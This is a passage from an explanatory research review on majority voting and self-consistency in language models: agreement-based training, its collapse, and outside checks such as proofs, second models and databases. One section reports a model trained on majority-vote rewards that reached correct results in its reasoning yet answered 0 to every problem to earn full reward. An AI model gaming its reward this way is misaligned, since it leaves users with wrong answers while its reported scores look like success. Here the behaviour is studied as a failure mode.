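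Asking a model to reason before summarizing can make the problem worse. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned first, it summarized 54.3% of conflicting documents faithfully, down from 69.6%. The gap between agreeing and conflicting documents was also larger for this model (26.1 percentage points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (7.2 points).

These experiments used one greedy summary per document, so they don't show how often the model would repeat a reversal in other samples. A reversal rate of about 47% could mean that nearly all samples reverse the central claim for half of the documents and almost none do for the rest. Consensus would then select the reversed claim for that half, and users couldn't detect the error from the level of agreement. The rate could also mean that the samples for most documents are divided, in which case users could treat the disagreement as a warning. Distinguishing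 these cases would require sampling many summaries of each document and checking the central claim in each one against the source.

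## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Training a model on the samples that agree best can reinforce the errors they share, and also changes how the model answers other questions. In mathematics, training on agreement has greatly raised accuracy even though the model wasn't given the correct answers. It has also led one model to answer 0 to unrelated science problems.

### Preferring consistent texts

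In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this on biographies and medical answers in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. A Llama model wrote several texts for each prompt. GPT-3.5 split the texts into claims and turned each claim into a question, which the Llama model then answered many times. Claims with more consistent answers scored higher. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the text with the higher average score in each pair.

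GPT-3.5 only prepared the claims and questions, so the model's samples alone determine which text is ranked as better. Tian and colleagues also ranked texts by checking their claims against Wikipedia. Training on either ranking raised the share of correct claims on new topics, but the Wikipedia ranking worked better. It reduced the error rate in biographies by 58% compared with the chat version of Llama 2.

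Training on a consistency score can also make a model leave out true details. In the invented example of the botanist, 18 of 20 biographies gave her birthplace, 13 gave her correct birth year, and 2 correctly said that she kept bees. If a program scores each claim by the share of biographies that include it, a biography with all three claims averages (0.90 + 0.65 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.55, and one without the bees averages 0.78. Training on this pair would make the model less likely to mention the bees. Asking a separate question about each claim avoids this only if the model answers the question about the bees consistently.

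In translation, such training has mainly been used to save time. In *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023), Finkelstein and Freitag trained models on translations chosen by MBR decoding, so that the models could later produce similar translations without comparing many samples. The trained models did better than the original models even when they learned only from their own translations. But MBR decoding compared the samples using a metric trained on human ratings, so the training signal did not come from the samples alone. If the metric doesn't penalize wrong numbers, the training data will contain them.

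Both methods score the texts once, before training. Most newer work recomputes the agreement as the model changes, and nearly all the measurements come from mathematics and science questions with exact answers.

### A reward for matching the majority

In reinforcement learning, a program gives each of a model's outputs a reward and adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on the correct answer. In 2025, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a majority vote. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran it as follows:

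1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.

2. The program takes the most frequent final answer as the label.

3. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.

4. The program adjusts the model using 32 of the responses, then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

The adjustment uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others for the same question. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, its advantage is

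$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and four have other wrong answers. The table shows the advantages calculated from the formula.

| Responses | Number | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, correct label |
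|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer (wrong) | 18 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Right answer | 10 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

When the majority answer is wrong, training on the majority vote discourages the right answer and encourages the wrong one, which then has an even larger majority in the next round. If all 32 responses to a question agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

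Despite this, TTRL raised accuracy for all five models that Liao and colleagues report on. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 → 3.5 | 0.6 → 28.6 | 7.7 → 63.2 |
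| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 → 36.4 | 12.5 → 71.7 | 50.4 → 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 16.9 | 4.4 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |

Some of these gains probably come from learning to present an answer in the expected form, especially where a model started near zero. When Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with correct answers in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the share of responses with an answer the program could read rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

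The models improved on questions they had not practiced, so they learned more than fixed answers to those they had. After training on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 65.5% on MATH-500, up from 32.7%. TTRL can also make the vote itself more accurate. Wilson and colleagues cite a result by Zuo and colleagues in which a vote among 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2% accuracy on MATH-500.

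Estimates of how close voting comes to training with correct answers depend heavily on the comparison. Wilson and colleagues calculated that TTRL achieved about 110% of the gain from correct answers in two earlier experiments. But TTRL trained on the test questions, while the models given correct answers trained on different ones. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions both ways. Its average over AIME, AMC and MATH-500 rose from 33.2% to 51.6% with voting and to 78.7% with correct answers, so voting achieved 40% of the gain. This comparison favors correct answers, because a model trained on the answers to its test questions can memorize them.

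### Full reward for one answer

Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a question with probability $p$. With many samples, the vote picks that answer, so the average reward is also $p$. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 when every sample agrees, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model could therefore earn the full reward without doing any mathematics by giving the same answer to every question.

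Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on science problems with majority-vote rewards. They show two of its responses from step 846, one to a problem about how to prepare a sugar solution and the other to a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning (68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second) but gave 0 as its final answer. The reward was 1 because all the samples agreed on 0.

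The model improved at first, and its performance collapsed only after about 500 steps. Once all its samples agreed, GRPO could no longer correct it, because every advantage was zero. Only a weak penalty for moving too far from the original model still affected training.

A summarizer could fail in the same way. If it answered every request with "The article describes recent events", its samples would agree perfectly, and a check for unsupported claims might find nothing wrong. Training on a consensus score would not reward a useful summary more than this one.

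Rahman and colleagues tested majority-vote rewards on several models, using 1,024 training problems for each. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Liao and colleagues report gains for Llama, but they measured accuracy on the questions the model trained on, while Rahman and colleagues used separate test questions.

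*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had already described improvement followed by collapse. Wilson and colleagues estimated final MATH-500 scores from its plots. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 78% whether the reward came from voting among its own samples or from correct answers, but Qwen3-14B reached 71% with voting, compared with 86.5% with correct answers.

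Rising agreement is therefore a poor sign of progress. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, the share of samples with the most frequent answer grew much faster when training used voting than when it used correct answers. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

The share of correct rewards can also be misleading. Shen and colleagues call a reward correct if it is 1 for a right response or 0 for a wrong one. In one TTRL run, 94.7% of rewards were correct at the start and 94.2% at the end. These figures are high partly because even when the majority answer is wrong, a wrong response that differs from it gets 0, which is the correct reward. In the final part of the run, 82% of the incorrect rewards went to wrong responses.

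Training on a wrong majority can also make right answers harder to find by sampling. After Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 questions with majority votes, at least one of 32 samples was right on 67% of the questions, compared with 92% after training with correct answers.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Majority-vote training improves accuracy even though a wrong vote trains the model toward a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at many questions together. A training step computes a change for each question in a batch, adds the changes, and applies the sum to parameters that the model uses for every question.

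Each change is a list of numbers, one per parameter, so it has a length and a direction like an arrow. Let $G_{\text{correct}}$ be the sum of the changes with correct labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum with majority-vote labels. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E$$

Here $E$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{correct}}$, and $\beta$ is called the shrinkage. A shrinkage of 0.2 means that the model moves only 80% as far in the correct direction, which slows training but does not misdirect it. $E$ does misdirect it, and $R$ is the length of $E$ relative to that of $G_{\text{correct}}$.

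Misdirection depends on how the errors from different questions add up. Suppose the vote is wrong on 30% of the questions. If their errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct changes share a direction, because they all improve the model's mathematics, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. For a batch of $B$ questions, the full formula is

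$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong vote, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of an error and of a correct change, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors, and the correct changes, align with each other. The table applies this to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and equal lengths. It uses $\rho_g = 0.022$, the value for Qwen3-4B on questions with a right majority.

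| Questions in the batch | $R$ if errors are unrelated | $R$ if errors align as closely as correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Larger batches remove most of the misdirection in the middle column, but they can't reduce it below 0.30 in the right-hand column, because the errors there grow as fast as the correct changes.

To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed both sums for the same responses to mathematics problems, using five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two sums with correct labels differ in direction if they come from different questions, and their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. When one sum used majority votes instead, the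 range was almost the same, 0.36 to 0.83.

After a correction for the limited number of questions, the estimated cosine between the voting and correct-label directions was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model. Estimates can exceed 1 even though a true cosine can't. The errors from wrong votes were also no more aligned with each other than the changes produced by random rewards were.

This also explains how a model can improve on a question with a wrong label. In batches of at least 64 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that had both right and wrong responses. The update based on majority votes still made right responses more probable on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch had a larger effect.

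### Flipping labels at random or by a rule

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by taking correct rewards for one model's responses and flipping some of them. Flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ gives a right response an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one an average of $\varepsilon$, so the difference shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the difference is 0.4, so the average update is 40% as long but has the same direction.

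They then flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, marking the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right, so every error encouraged shorter responses. The table shows the estimated cosine with the correct-label direction.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the direction of the update, although the estimate at 30% is too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping them by length made the update nearly perpendicular to the correct direction. The number of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether they all push the model the same way.

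The majority vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of these responses. Rewards that favor one kind of response on every question, such as confident responses, also missed the correct direction, though mostly by much less than flipping by length did.

These measurements cover single updates, but Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance in complete training runs. They replaced some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error a vote makes. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models improved nearly as much as with correct labels. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong.

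### Similar steps, different outcomes

Two training runs can start in the same direction and still produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems in the same order, once with majority votes as labels and once with correct labels. Each step used 256 problems, and they tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Training | Gain for a single sample, in points | Accuracy of a vote among 64 samples |
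|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.7% |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 77.2% |
| Correct labels | 26.2 | 84.5% |

Training on majority votes achieved 90% of the gain from training on correct labels when measured on single samples, but only about a quarter of the gain when measured on the vote among 64 samples. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have given most often in 64.

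Training corrected some wrong majority answers. Among the hardest problems in MATH-500, none of which the model had trained on, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66, and training corrected 13 of these (20%). Drawing new samples from the same model corrected about 7% of wrong majority answers. Of the 68 majority answers that were initially right, three became wrong after training.

At step 20, the voting update still pointed within 14 degrees of the correct-label update for the same problems, with only 2% shrinkage, so Wilson and colleagues can't attribute the final difference to misdirection within single steps. Part of it may come from errors that build up over time. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the correct updates. Errors that overlap even this slightly accumulate faster than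 unrelated ones.

The collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed, in which the model answered 0 to every problem, fits this account. Early in training, wrong majority answers differ from one problem to the next, so their effects largely cancel. Once a default answer starts winning votes on many problems, its errors would all push the model the same way and add up. Neither study measured the errors when a collapse began, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

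Training length also differed. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, while the Qwen2.5-3B model collapsed after about 500. That model used 64 of its 1,024 problems per step, so by then it had seen each problem about 31 times. Wilson and colleagues expect repeated problems to be risky because the same errors recur, but repetition does not always cause a collapse. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 30 AIME problems 40 times each, in only 120 steps, and its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 20.2%.

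Another difference is whether the labels change as the model does. Rahman and colleagues fixed their wrong labels in advance, so a model that always answered 0 would have lost nearly all its reward. With a majority vote, the label becomes 0 as soon as most samples answer 0. Fixing the labels would prevent this, but it can make updates less effective. When Wilson and colleagues labeled the responses from step 20 with the original model's majority answers, the update moved only 63% as far in the correct direction as an update using correct labels. The figure was 98% when they used the current model's own votes, although the two sets of majority labels were almost equally accurate.

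The condition that errors must not share a direction may be hard to meet for free text. In earlier experiments, comparison functions gave higher scores to certain lengths and common words regardless of the source's content. A reward based on such a function would push the model in the same direction on every document, much like the rule that flipped labels by length. Larger batches would not remove that bias. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect only in mathematics, so its size for summaries is unknown.

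### Giving checked answers more votes

One remedy is to check the samples before the vote decides the reward. In the method by Liao and colleagues, a second language model translates each response into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the answer in the response, that response counts as five votes instead of one.

In the example with 18 votes for a wrong answer and 10 for the right one, each response that passes the check adds four votes. The right answer wins if its passing responses outnumber the wrong answer's by at least three, so the check can make some mistakes but has to favor right responses.

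This method beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of problems. The average gain per model ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, an average of 1.5 more correct answers per attempt at the 30 problems.

Running the code mattered, since the AIME score was 18.3% when the second model judged the responses without running anything. The second model did not need to be better at mathematics, as it scored only 1.7% on AIME itself. Its checks were right about 73% of the time for this model's responses, which may be why counting only the responses that passed worked less well than giving them extra votes. With an even smaller checking model, the labels were less stable than with plain voting.

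The benefit was much larger on a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of them before training and 48.6% after ordinary TTRL. With a logic program checking the responses, it solved 78.5%. Voting alone had made the model slightly worse, so this gain depended on the outside check.

### Rewarding only what a proof confirms

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. It takes the most common answer among the samples, and a program tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1. Only the most common answer needs a proof, which limits the computation.

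The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in programming, instruction following and general knowledge. All training used mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | JURY-RL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

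With the proof check, the scores matched those from correct answers. The check still made mistakes, because a program must first translate each problem into Lean and may translate it wrongly. Of the answers the check accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% when a language model judged the answers.

When a proof fails, the answer may be wrong or the proof may just be too hard to find. In that case, JURY-RL gives the majority answer a slight penalty and divides small rewards and penalties among the other answers according to how common they are. Giving every response 0 would be safe, but the model would learn nothing from that question.

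Suppose four of eight responses share an unproved answer, two share another, and the last two each give a different one. With the published settings, the rewards are −0.003 for each of the four, +0.086 for each of the two that share the second answer, and −0.081 for each of the last two. Here the method mainly encourages the second most common answer, which has not been verified either. Even so, average scores were 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than when every response received a reward of 0 after a failed proof.

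Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. The average score fell to 28.3 for Qwen3-1.7B and 34.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, and neither model solved any AIME problems. They take this as evidence that rewarding unproved majorities causes collapse. But this version gives the majority answer a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, just as plain majority voting does, and plain voting scored 32.6 and 41.4. Unless the runs differed in some unreported way, the gap shows how much two runs with the same rule can vary, so differences of two or three points between methods are less certain than they look.

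### Training a checker on a few known answers

Researchers who have correct answers to some similar questions can use them to train a model to recognize when the majority answer is wrong. Shen and colleagues did this in TRUER. In one experiment, they used 130 MATH-500 questions with known answers to develop a checker, and the other 370, without their answers, for the main training.

The checker learned to score individual solutions from 0 to 9. Its training gave extra weight to wrong answers that had won the vote and right answers that had lost it, because agreement is misleading in those cases. During the main training, the checker stays fixed and examines the most frequent answer, then the second most frequent if it rejects the first. If it rejects both, no response gets a reward.

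This reduced incorrect rewards from 5,100 to 3,365 across the same 92,160 responses. Rewards for wrong responses fell by 73%, but more correct responses went unrewarded.

TRUER had higher accuracy than ordinary TTRL in all nine combinations of model, checker and question set. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, the gain was only 0.8 points, two-thirds of the small difference between TTRL and training with correct answers. The best-supported result is for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC, where Shen and colleagues repeated the training three times. The gains there were 3.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points, about half of the difference between TTRL and training with correct answers.

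The checker has to learn from those known answers. On AIME, TTRL reached 20.2% accuracy without a checker, 19.0% with an untrained checker of 1.7 billion parameters, and 21.5% with a trained one.

This remedy seems the easiest to extend to free text, because a trained checker needs neither a program to run nor a theorem to prove. Shen and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. Applying it to summaries would also require judging each claim separately, because the most common version of a summary can be only partly right.

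### Slowing the collapse or preparing the model

Some methods try to prevent collapse without checking any answers. Yang and colleagues reduce a question's influence on training when its samples contain very few different answers. Together with a vote weighted by the model's confidence, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the three sets of mathematics problems from 51.6% to at most 53.8%. Training with correct answers raised it to 78.7%. Such a penalty can slow the move toward one answer, but it also applies when the samples agree because the answer is right.

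Another approach changes the model before reinforcement learning begins. Rahman and colleagues found that models whose reasoning supported their answers kept improving longer than models that often reached an answer without justifying it. Varied responses alone did not help. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but many of its right answers did not follow from its reasoning.

They tested whether preparatory training could change this for Llama-3.2-3B. They first trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with complete reasoning that ended in the right answer. Majority-vote rewards then improved its accuracy on separate test problems, and improved it more if the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. When the first stage used the same problems with only the final solutions and no reasoning, majority-vote training brought no substantial improvement.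 The majority-vote training used no labels, but its success depended on an earlier stage that used known answers.

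## Which outside evidence catches the mistakes that samples share?

Suppose all of a model's sampled summaries wrongly say that Aldmoor's library will shut on 12 March. More samples from the same model and prompt will repeat that date, and weighting the samples differently won't remove it. Althoubi tested votes that gave more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident. These weighted votes were not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and they chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

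A check can catch a mistake that the samples share only if it uses information that doesn't lead to the same mistake. It can involve changing the question, asking a different model, or consulting a document, database or program. Its value depends on how much more often it contradicts wrong answers than right ones. The table gives an invented example in which 20% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong and the check contradicts 10% of the right ones.

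| Share of wrong answers the check disputes | Share of disputed answers that are wrong | Share of undisputed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 8% |
| 30% | 43% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the check disputes right and wrong answers equally often, so its result carries no information.

### Rephrasing the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which rewording the question exposes a repeated error. When asked whether 3691 is a prime number, a model kept answering no and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. It correctly said yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

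Their method, SAC3, automates this:

1. A language model writes ten rephrasings of the question and discards any that it judges to have a different meaning.

2. The original model answers each rephrasing.

3. A second model answers the original question and the rephrasings.

4. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It needs to see the questions because "no" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?"

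5. The share of pairs that disagree with the original is the warning score. Users can compute it from the rephrasings alone, from the second model alone, or from both.

The table shows how often each version rated a wrong GPT-3.5 answer as more suspicious than a right one, on 250 questions from each of two datasets. The second model was the open Guanaco-33B.

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
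|---|---|---|
| Ten samples for the original question | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| Second model | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Rephrased questions and second model | 87.0% | 77.2% |

On questions about prime numbers, rephrasing raised the figure from 65.9% to 99.4%. That test was easier than it looks because every number in it was prime and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that confirmed every number as prime, without testing any, would have scored perfectly. Rephrasing gained about seven points on open questions, which is a better guide to how much it helps.

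Errors in newer models often persist when the wording changes, as the altered finance questions and Ding's data on GPT-4.1 showed. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), voting over ten paraphrased prompts made a model's labels for social science texts much more stable, but not necessarily more correct.

Mixing prompts also brought no reliable gain on the olympiad-level problems that Nitarach used, which came from AIMO 3, a 2026 competition. When all eight samples used the same alternative strategy, the model solved 37 of 50 problems by starting from small cases, 39 by working backwards and 36 by classifying the problem first, compared with an average of 39.3 with the original prompt. When prompted to write code first, it solved 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test. At a lower temperature, where samples vary less, it solved 36 with mixed prompts and 38 with the original.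 Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but none of the strategies was clearly better than the original prompt.

SAC3 used new wording to detect wrong answers, while the competition used it to choose an answer by vote. Rephrasing helps a detector whenever it makes the model contradict a wrong answer, even if the new answer is also wrong, but it helps a vote only if it makes the right answer more common relative to the most common wrong answer.

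### Asking another model

A second model can contradict an error that the first repeats however the question is worded, but only if the second model can answer the question. In one SAC3 test, every answer falsely claimed that there had been a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college. Rephrasing the question caught 97.0% of these errors. Using Guanaco-33B as the second model caught only 45.6%, because it refused to answer many of the questions, and combining it with rephrasing lowered the detection rate to 85.6%.

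Tan and colleagues developed a check that doesn't require the second model to write an answer. Their earlier classifiers looked for signs of error in the numbers a model computes internally. The cross-model probe adds a second model, the verifier, which reads the question and the first model's answer. Another classifier then scores the verifier's internal numbers, and the program combines the two scores:

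$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the one that works best on a separate set of labeled answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers were trained on trivia questions instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The probe raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.10 in all 16 combinations of model, test set and training set, but these errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones in every case.

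Part of the gain comes from using a better model. The table shows results for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, where the model's own classifier scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's classifier alone | Both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small verifiers did worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own classifier, but adding them still helped, so they must have contributed different information. The large verifiers did nearly as well alone as in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weighting gave the original model zero weight.

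The probe needs only one reading by the verifier, but it also needs labeled examples and access to the internal numbers of both models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the texts. They calculate two averages: the similarity among a model's own samples, $S_{\text{own}}$, and the similarity between its samples and those of other models, $S_{\text{cross}}$. The warning score is

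$$\underbrace{(1 - S_{\text{own}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{cross}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$$

Suppose that all of a model's samples wrongly give 12 March as the closing date, but only a quarter of the other models' samples do. If similarity is 1 when two answers give the same date and 0 otherwise, the first term, disagreement among the model's own samples, is 0. The second term, disagreement with the other models' samples, is 0.75, so only the second term indicates a possible error. If all the other models' samples also give 12 March, both terms are 0 and the error goes undetected.

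Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including translation and summarization. Two samples from each model separated right outputs from wrong ones better than ten samples from one model. Disagreement between models was most informative in translation and in tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions. Summaries are harder, because two models can choose different facts from an article without either being wrong.

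They also found that the second term distinguished right from wrong answers best when a model's own samples agreed. But to save computation, a 2025 method by Xue and colleagues consults a second model only when the first model's samples show an intermediate level of disagreement, so it skips the errors that all the samples share.

A second model can also help choose between samples that disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the reasoning of several samples into a tree that splits wherever the steps diverge. At each split, an auditor model compares the next few steps on each branch and picks the better-supported branch. This method was about 3.2 points more accurate on average than a majority vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one sample was right,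 it found the right answer 65% of the time. If all the samples make the same mistake, however, the tree doesn't split there, so the auditor can't catch it.

### How often do different models share an error?

All these methods rely on different models making different mistakes, but studies seem to disagree about how often they do. Tan and colleagues designed their probe after finding that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found considerable overlap among the models on two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more among 15 models answering 305 multiple-choice questions. The table shows what each study counted.

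| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a shared error | Answer format | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Those on which Qwen2.5-14B repeats a wrong answer | Llama-3.1-70B consistently makes the same error | Free text | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Those that both models get wrong | Same wrong option | Four options | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Those that both models get wrong | Same wrong option | Mostly ten options | 42.3% |
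| Manrique and colleagues | Those that some models get wrong | Failing models choose the same wrong option | Four options | 87% |

The choice of questions can explain much of the gap. Suppose one model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. A second model answers 50 of them correctly, gives the first model's wrong answer to 30 and gives a different wrong answer to 20. Kim and colleagues would leave out the 50 correct answers and report that the models agree on 30 of 50, or 60%. Tan and colleagues would keep all 100 questions and count only those on which the second model consistently repeats the first model's error. If it does so on 10 of the 30, their rate is 10%.

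The answer format also affects how often wrong models agree. By chance alone, two wrong models would agree a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face. If models either share an error or guess evenly among the wrong options, the observed rates imply that when both are wrong, they share an error about 40% of the time on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, a smaller gap than between the raw rates. Chance adds almost nothing to the free-text rate that Tan and colleagues report.

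Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, allowing for the models' preference for certain answer positions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from each model's position preferences. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models, though each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions.

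The 87% in the Colombian study would also be higher than a rate based on pairs if it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. For example, if eight of ten failing models choose the same wrong option and the other two each choose a different one, 80% chose the most popular option, but only 62% of the pairs match.

Some shared errors come from the questions themselves. Among the ten hardest questions, Manrique and colleagues found two that depended on a government resolution the models hadn't received, one about a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models can all get such questions wrong without sharing a misconception.

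A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the best model did better. The vote gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest, which would lower its accuracy even if their errors were unrelated. Someone who doesn't yet know which model is best might still prefer the vote.

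They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is no evidence of collective knowledge.

Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that those from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

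Even on very hard questions, models do not always make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%.

It is therefore worth comparing the first model's answer with a second model's, which may well be correct where the first repeats an error. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent expert, especially if the two models are related or both very capable.

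### Checking against a database or document

A source document can reveal an error even if every model makes it. The article about Aldmoor's library gives the closing date as 30 June, so a source check like the one in ConSUM can reject 12 March no matter how many summaries contain it. For questions without a source text, a program has to find the evidence first.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of check with sampling on the same claims. They gave four models 528 prompts about chemicals and materials. A program extracted claims such as a compound's formula and looked them up in scientific databases. When a claim didn't match, the program gave the model the reference value and asked it to correct the answer. Among answers that stated a formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%.

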